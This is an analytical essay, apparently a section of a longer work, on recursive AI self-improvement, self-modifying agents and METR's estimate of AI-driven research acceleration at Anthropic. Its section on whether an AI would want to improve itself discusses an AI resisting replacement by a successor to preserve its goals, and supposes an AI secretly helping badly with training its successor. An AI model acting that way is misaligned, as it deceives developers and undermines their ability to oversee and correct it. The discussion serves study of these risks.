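*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) contrasts the search for provable improvements with a system that engineers and tests its own replacement. Unlike a proof, which covers every case the axioms describe, testing covers only the cases somebody tries. But testing can work where nobody knows how to write the axioms. For instance, a tool for running tests that suits a programming agent in one set-up may confuse an agent in another, even though such a tool seems certain to help.

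Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave this example in *Darwin Gödel Machine* and built a system that relies on testing. It starts with one programming agent, a language model with some code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive. In the main experiment, the system tested new versions on up to 60 programming tasks, and the most promising ones on 200.

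Agents with high scores and few descendants are the most likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive has some chance. This helped, because the line that led to the best agent included two versions that did worse than their parents. Along the way, agents learned to replace particular strings in a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

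The table gives the share of tasks solved on two benchmarks. SWE-bench tasks are repairs to real software, and Polyglot tasks are exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after a search on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
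| SWE-bench, after a search on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The drop from 38% to 30.7% on Polyglot shows a danger of selecting agents by their test scores. If 80 agents each had a 40% chance of solving any task, and each tried 60 tasks, the luckiest would probably score about 55%. A system that keeps the highest scorers will therefore select partly for luck as well as for real improvement. But the improvement here was clearly real, because most of the gain survived on the full benchmark, and agents that had not encountered Polyglot during the search also did much better on it.

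There is also some evidence that the improvement was recursive. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues let only the original agent write the modifications, progress soon tapered off, so the later agents seem to have been better at improving agents. However, the language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the modifications) never changed, and neither did the rules for picking and testing agents. The system improved its tools and working methods, which may not have much room for further improvement. Yampolskiy describes how a program that speeds up other programs might gain 20% the first time it works on its own code, 3% the second time, and nothing after a few more rounds.

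Later systems change some parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to its potential for further improvement, and their system judges agents partly by how well their descendants do. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to make modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

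A-Evolve-Training went further and changed a model's weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. Chen and colleagues report that the system ran the later stages of a model's training for several weeks without human help, choosing the data, starting the training runs and deciding what to keep. The result came eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, with a score of 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. People still set the system's objective and the range of changes it could try.

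### What tells the machine that it has improved

Chen and colleagues argue that everyone who builds a self-improving system is betting that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". They rank these signals from most to least reliable, starting with proof checkers, then the results of running code, and ending with a model's evaluation of its own work. Self-improvement has worked best with the more reliable signals, although they call this a pattern in the literature, not a measured law.

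The signals at the bottom can be nearly useless. In one experiment, models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds, and the amount of change per round fell by 55%. The models were mostly rewording what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round was enough to make them revise substantially again. When training rewards answers based on the model's own confidence, the result can be worse, because training then reinforces the mistakes the model is most sure about.

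*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) goes further and proposes as a law that no loop creates capability and every gain comes from outside the loop. AlphaGo Zero is a difficult case for this law because it started with only the rules of Go. If the rules count as the source of its ability, the law may be true, but it doesn't limit self-improvement much.

Weak signals also make it hard to judge claims of success. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) checks whether a study measured its main result on the same tasks that selected the changes, and whether it compared the self-improvement loop with an ordinary search on the same budget. By the first test, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score of 28.9% on a benchmark it hadn't used to select changes is better evidence than its 38% on the benchmark it used for selection.

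Finding a signal for choosing what to work on is particularly difficult. A system can have an accurate test and still might spend years getting better at something that no longer matters. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a study in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded them. The agents were good at building the software for experiments, but they kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed. Salvaggio compares this kind of closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker.

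The objection shows that a loop needs contact with something outside itself, but this doesn't have to be a person. A new chip's speed, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Systems may also learn to notice when a signal has become unreliable. A-Evolve-Training found that its internal score kept reaching record highs while its results on the outside test didn't improve, and it began to treat such highs as evidence against a change. So the need for good signals seems more likely to slow an explosion and make it uneven than to rule it out.

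### A threshold of introspection

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose that lasting self-improvement also requires a machine to have a good enough model of itself. They start from an idea of von Neumann's. A factory is usually more complicated than anything it makes, but von Neumann thought that machines above a certain level of complexity could build others as complex as themselves, or more so. Below that level, machines would produce simpler and simpler ones.

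John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine carries a tape with a complete description of itself. It copies the tape, builds a new machine from the description, and gives the new machine the copy. Software can do something similar. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that for any computable procedure that works on a program's code, there is a program that applies this procedure to its own code. Such a program could simulate itself for a limited time, evaluate the result and make a change. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this kind of introspection.

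They conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". Models can often predict which questions they will get wrong, but studies conflict on whether a model has any better access to its own workings than another model would. A model's weights are also far too large to fit in its working memory.

But complete self-knowledge doesn't seem necessary for improvement. Evolution improved brains without any description of how they work, and engineers improve neural networks that they can't fully explain. In both cases, trial and selection take the place of understanding. Self-knowledge isn't sufficient either, since a program a few lines long can print its own code and never improve anything. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang limit their claim to a formal model and admit that introspection wouldn't guarantee better performance. Their proposal is therefore more plausible as an account of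 what a machine would need to redesign itself deliberately and without outside help, but an intelligence explosion could happen without that kind of redesign.

### Which "self" improves?

Yampolskiy points out that little of the original code may be left after several rounds of recursive self-improvement, and asks what the "self" is in that case. He suggests avoiding the question by talking about "recursive source-code improvement", in which a system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. The question is easy to answer for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its language model stays the same while its tools improve. A model that trains a successor with new weights is closer to creating a different system than to improving itself.

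This makes no difference to Good's argument, but it matters for deciding who is responsible for the improvement. Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone who calls a process autonomous should specify how much people are involved and where.

It also matters to a machine that has goals. A successor may keep all of the original's knowledge but have different goals. Judged by the original's goals, that successor is a rival, however much code they share.

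### Would an AI want to improve itself?

The usual view is that nearly any AI with a goal would want to become more intelligent. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that being smarter probably helps you get more of whatever you want. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, replies that an AI would have the same reason to fear a more intelligent successor as people do, because a successor that didn't share the AI's goals could defeat them. An AI that didn't know how to give a successor the right goals would therefore have a strong reason not to build one. This would be what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater.

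Some readers objected that an AI that modifies itself isn't creating a rival. Salib, writing as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, answered that the modified AI might also have different goals, and if so, would want to keep them and would not change back. This seems right, since a person offered a pill that doubled their intelligence but might make them stop loving their children would have reason to refuse it, even though they would still be the same person afterward.

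The strength of this reason depends on the AI's other options. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of achieving its goal as it is, and would certainly achieve it after an improvement that left the goal intact. Even if it would have no chance after an improvement that changed the goal, it should go ahead whenever the goal has more than a 10% chance of surviving. If it already had a 90% chance of success, it should go ahead only if the goal's chance of survival was above 90%. Salib's argument therefore works best for an AI that is already secure, because an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has much less to lose.

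Some improvements also carry little risk. An AI that runs the same program on more or faster computers doesn't have to work out how to give a new mind the right goals. A speed explosion could therefore begin even if every AI refused to redesign itself.

On the Lawfare podcast, Salib said that the danger is lower than the standard story suggests if AI systems can recognise the risk of self-improvement before they can improve themselves. The order could easily be reversed, because a system can be excellent at writing training code without considering what goals its successor will have. If there are many AI systems, those that place no weight on preserving their goals are likely to improve themselves first.

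Salib's argument is also about what an AI would choose for itself, but so far people decide whether to train the next model. An AI that cares about its goals might refuse to help, or might help badly and hide it. Either could slow an intelligence explosion, but in the second case the developers would have a system secretly working against them.

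## AI companies that use AI to build AI

At the leading AI companies, people still decide whether to train the next model, but AI systems now do much of the work of building it. The companies' records can therefore be used to test the argument for an intelligence explosion. That argument requires that AI can do research on AI, that each gain helps produce further gains, that the returns hold up as problems get harder, and that the rounds of improvement get shorter. Most of the published figures concern the first condition, and a company's AI systems could be very capable researchers without the other three being met.

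### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much finished code per day to the company's shared programs as they did between 2021 and 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of this code. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and most vaguely specified coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also gives each new model a program for training AI and measures how much faster the model can make it run. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast.

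These figures show that AI can do much of the engineering in AI research. It is harder to say how much more research gets done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies. He argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. He gave this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree. In one common model of this kind, output is proportional to

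code^a × other work^(1 − a)

where a is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. For a researcher who spent half her time coding, eight times as much code gives 8^½, or about 2.8 times the output. If she spent a third of it coding, the gain is exactly twofold, and with a fifth it is only about 1.5-fold. It also shrinks if Claude writes longer code than a person would. If Claude needs twice as many lines for the same job, the researcher who spent half her time coding is only twice as productive.

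### METR's criticism in May

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but on the basis of evidence other than Anthropic's, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that it had automated any important field. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought had too few respondents, poor framing and answer options that were too coarse. METR also cited its own earlier research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be. In addition, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

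METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research. In Bostrom's 18-month example, the system's contribution grows smoothly, and it speeds up progress well before it does most of the work. A company that watches only for full automation could therefore miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

### Two years of progress in one

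METR then measured the acceleration at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

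The public part of the estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
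| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before. Each doubling of training efficiency adds about the same number of points to the index, so a steady rise in the score already reflects exponential growth in efficiency. If a year of progress used to be equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power, a year at twice the pace is equivalent to a hundredfold increase.

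METR guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, progress without the extra help from AI would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR also thought that other factors had probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025.

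One such factor could be a better training method. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability around the time models began to reason at length before answering. The fourth measure, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. People developed the first reasoning models, and a new method of this kind can speed up progress for a while even if AI does not help with AI research.

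The estimate for all developers is also a reason for caution. If Anthropic used to improve its models unusually slowly, or if its earlier scores were too low, some of the increase from 1.4 to 1.9 reflects a low starting point. But METR also considered that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its scores would be the better guide. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) mentions the opposite worry, that Anthropic's recent models fit the benchmarks too closely.

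### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to say where material was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it, but readers can't check the 80% figure, which matters most for judging whether gains in AI feed into further gains.

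Even the full evidence might not have settled the question, because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding supports the assumption that returns will hold up, at least for a short time, but readers cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

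The exact size of the acceleration matters to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company said the figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, but the confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to determine whether the true figure is above or below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but concludes that those models had plausibly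 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much faster are the researchers?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power for training. Let f be the share that used to come from better methods. If overall progress is now twice as fast and computing power is growing as before, better methods must be arriving m times as fast, where

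fm + (1 − f) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/f

If f is one half, m is 3, and if f is two thirds, m is 2.5. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research effort is proportional to the square root of each. Labour must then have increased by a factor of m², or between four and nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help from AI. Cotra concludes that the gain in labour may by now be about tenfold, equivalent to giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes.

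The squaring in the second step assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. Getting new methods three times as fast would take only 4.3 times as much labour if labour mattered more, with an exponent of three quarters, but 81 times as much if it mattered less, with an exponent of one quarter.

Cotra notes that her result is close to the twelvefold gain that some of Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. By the formula for bottlenecks, AI could make researchers ten times as fast by doing 95% of their work twenty times as fast, if the other 5% took as long as before. But a tenfold gain would be impossible if more than a tenth of the work took as long as before. METR reported that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help,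 although researchers described "signs of life". Researchers may be able to avoid slow work by choosing projects that suit AI, but on this evidence I think a gain well below tenfold is more likely.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had already questioned a smaller gain, the fourfold one reported by Anthropic, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He argued that a gain that large would mean Anthropic would be just as well off without AI assistance if every technical employee worked four times as fast, even in meetings and while thinking. He considered this very unlikely. He had also expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate counts against that forecast, but it doesn't show that the staff were right about their own productivity.

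### Is the feedback strong enough?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop between AI and AI research into three links. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case that greater capability leads to more labour, because a moderate gain in capability seems to have brought a lot of additional labour. They are weaker evidence that labour increases total effort. If each idea had required a fixed amount of computing power, more labour could not have doubled the pace of research. METR's result therefore counts against the most pessimistic estimate in Whitfill and Wu's study, in which additional researchers contribute nothing without more large experiments. But a shortage of computing power could still slow research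 later.

The evidence on whether research effort will keep making AI more capable is more mixed. Davidson points out that some recent progress came from methods such as reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and that these methods made progress easier than before. If AI sped up research less than METR thinks, each unit of research must have produced more progress than he had expected, which would also make an explosion more likely. But easy progress may run out. He concludes that full automation of AI research is probably closer than he had thought, but that an explosion afterwards is "far from inevitable".

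The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated in July was a gain in research productivity of about 15% per point on the index, or about 7% on the faster estimate of efficiency growth. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in labour would multiply research effort by √10, or about 3.2, if labour and experiments mattered equally. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, this is about 7.5% per point. The average would be lower if it included Anthropic's newer models, which presumably score higher than Opus 4.8. So even with Cotra's high estimate, the feedback is about half the main threshold and close to the lower one.

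METR's findings also come from a company that kept adding computing power, so they can't show that progress would go on accelerating with a fixed stock of chips.

We also can't infer much from the doubling about what will happen next. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years of progress at the old rate, but if it keeps doubling each year, they will bring 4 + 8 + 16 = 28 years' worth. Cotra calls compounding acceleration the naive extrapolation, which would lead to superintelligence within a year. One doubling fits that forecast, but it also fits a single jump like the ones Hanson found in the history of the world economy.

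### Time horizons

METR's other main measure, the time horizon (the length of task that a system completes half the time), doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that it is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour.

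At this rate the time horizon grows about tenfold a year and would reach 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks, in November 2027. In METR's original data, for 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months, so growth seems to have sped up, but METR has changed its tasks since then. In January, METR (2026) noted that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

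Time horizons are mainly evidence about whether AI can do research. Showing that gains lead to further gains would also require data on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

An example illustrates Ord's warning about an infinite time horizon. Suppose a system has a 2.5% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Its time horizon, the amount of work it completes without such a mistake half the time, is then about 27 hours, since 0.975²⁷ is about 0.5. If engineers reduce the chance to 0.25%, the time horizon rises to about 277 hours. If they reduce it to zero, the time horizon becomes infinite. But the system has only become more reliable at work it could already do, so this would not be a singularity in Good's sense.

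The time horizon also varies widely with the kind of task. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, expected that by the end of 2026 AI systems would have time horizons of years to decades on difficult software tasks that need few new ideas and can be checked easily and with few resources. A system could therefore have a time horizon of decades on some tasks and a few days on others. The time horizon that matters for an intelligence explosion is the one on the tasks that hold up AI research, which may be neither of these.

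### Research without a clear test

In November METR also tested models on some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

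METR's result fits the study Salvaggio cites, in which AI agents persisted with research approaches that had obviously failed. Designing a test for AI is a normal part of AI research, so the result is direct evidence that current systems can't yet do all of that research. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, and nobody knows how long the remaining gap will last.

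Even on ordinary software, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests, according to one of METR's *Notes* from March. If researchers had to throw away half of what their AI systems wrote, benchmark scores would exaggerate how much the systems help them.

Counting discoveries avoids some of these problems, because a discovery is useful regardless of how a model performs on a benchmark. In another of the notes, from August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate. Any such count has changed a lot since then, because OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers in October and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. These results strengthen the case that AI can do original research.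 They don't show that AI research itself has sped up unless the discoveries help to build better AI, as a faster training algorithm would and a theorem about prime numbers probably wouldn't.

### Are the rounds getting shorter?

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR measured how fast scores were rising, and they could rise twice as fast either because each new system takes half as long to build or because each one improves on the last by twice as much.

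Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each scores five points more than the last. It could double its rate of progress by releasing a model every three months with the same five-point gain, or by keeping the six-month schedule and gaining ten points each time. The score rises by 20 points a year in both cases, but only the first shortens the generation time. By Ord's theorem, growth can't become infinite unless generation times shrink, so the difference matters for predicting an explosion. METR didn't publish acceleration figures for the separate stages of training, which might have shown whether any stage had become shorter.

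The data on code also don't show whether rounds of improvement are getting shorter. If a team writes its training code in a day instead of a week, the next model arrives six days sooner, which is a small change when the training run takes three months. Of the four assumptions, the one that rounds get shorter has the least support from current practice.

### Forecasts from inside the field

People who follow this evidence closely still disagree about how soon AI will do all the research. In May, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by then at a little under 30%, about double his earlier estimate. In February, Kwa described a simple model that predicted 99% automation in about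 2032.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the American government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They said the companies were close to fully automating that research. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to slow down and argued that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. These are opinions, although some come from people who have used models that the public hasn't seen. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey is a reason not to treat these opinions as measurements, because people can work with an AI system every day and still misjudge how much it speeds them up.

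The think tank IFP assessed the employees' letter and concluded that there is empirical evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but that its effect on the pace of AI progress is less well understood. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a similar disagreement between observers who regard the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software. The second view is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate, because researchers used ordinary software throughout the earlier period too, so such software can't easily explain why progress has since doubled in speed. But someone who doubts METR's 80% figure can still attribute much of the change to better training methods that people discovered.
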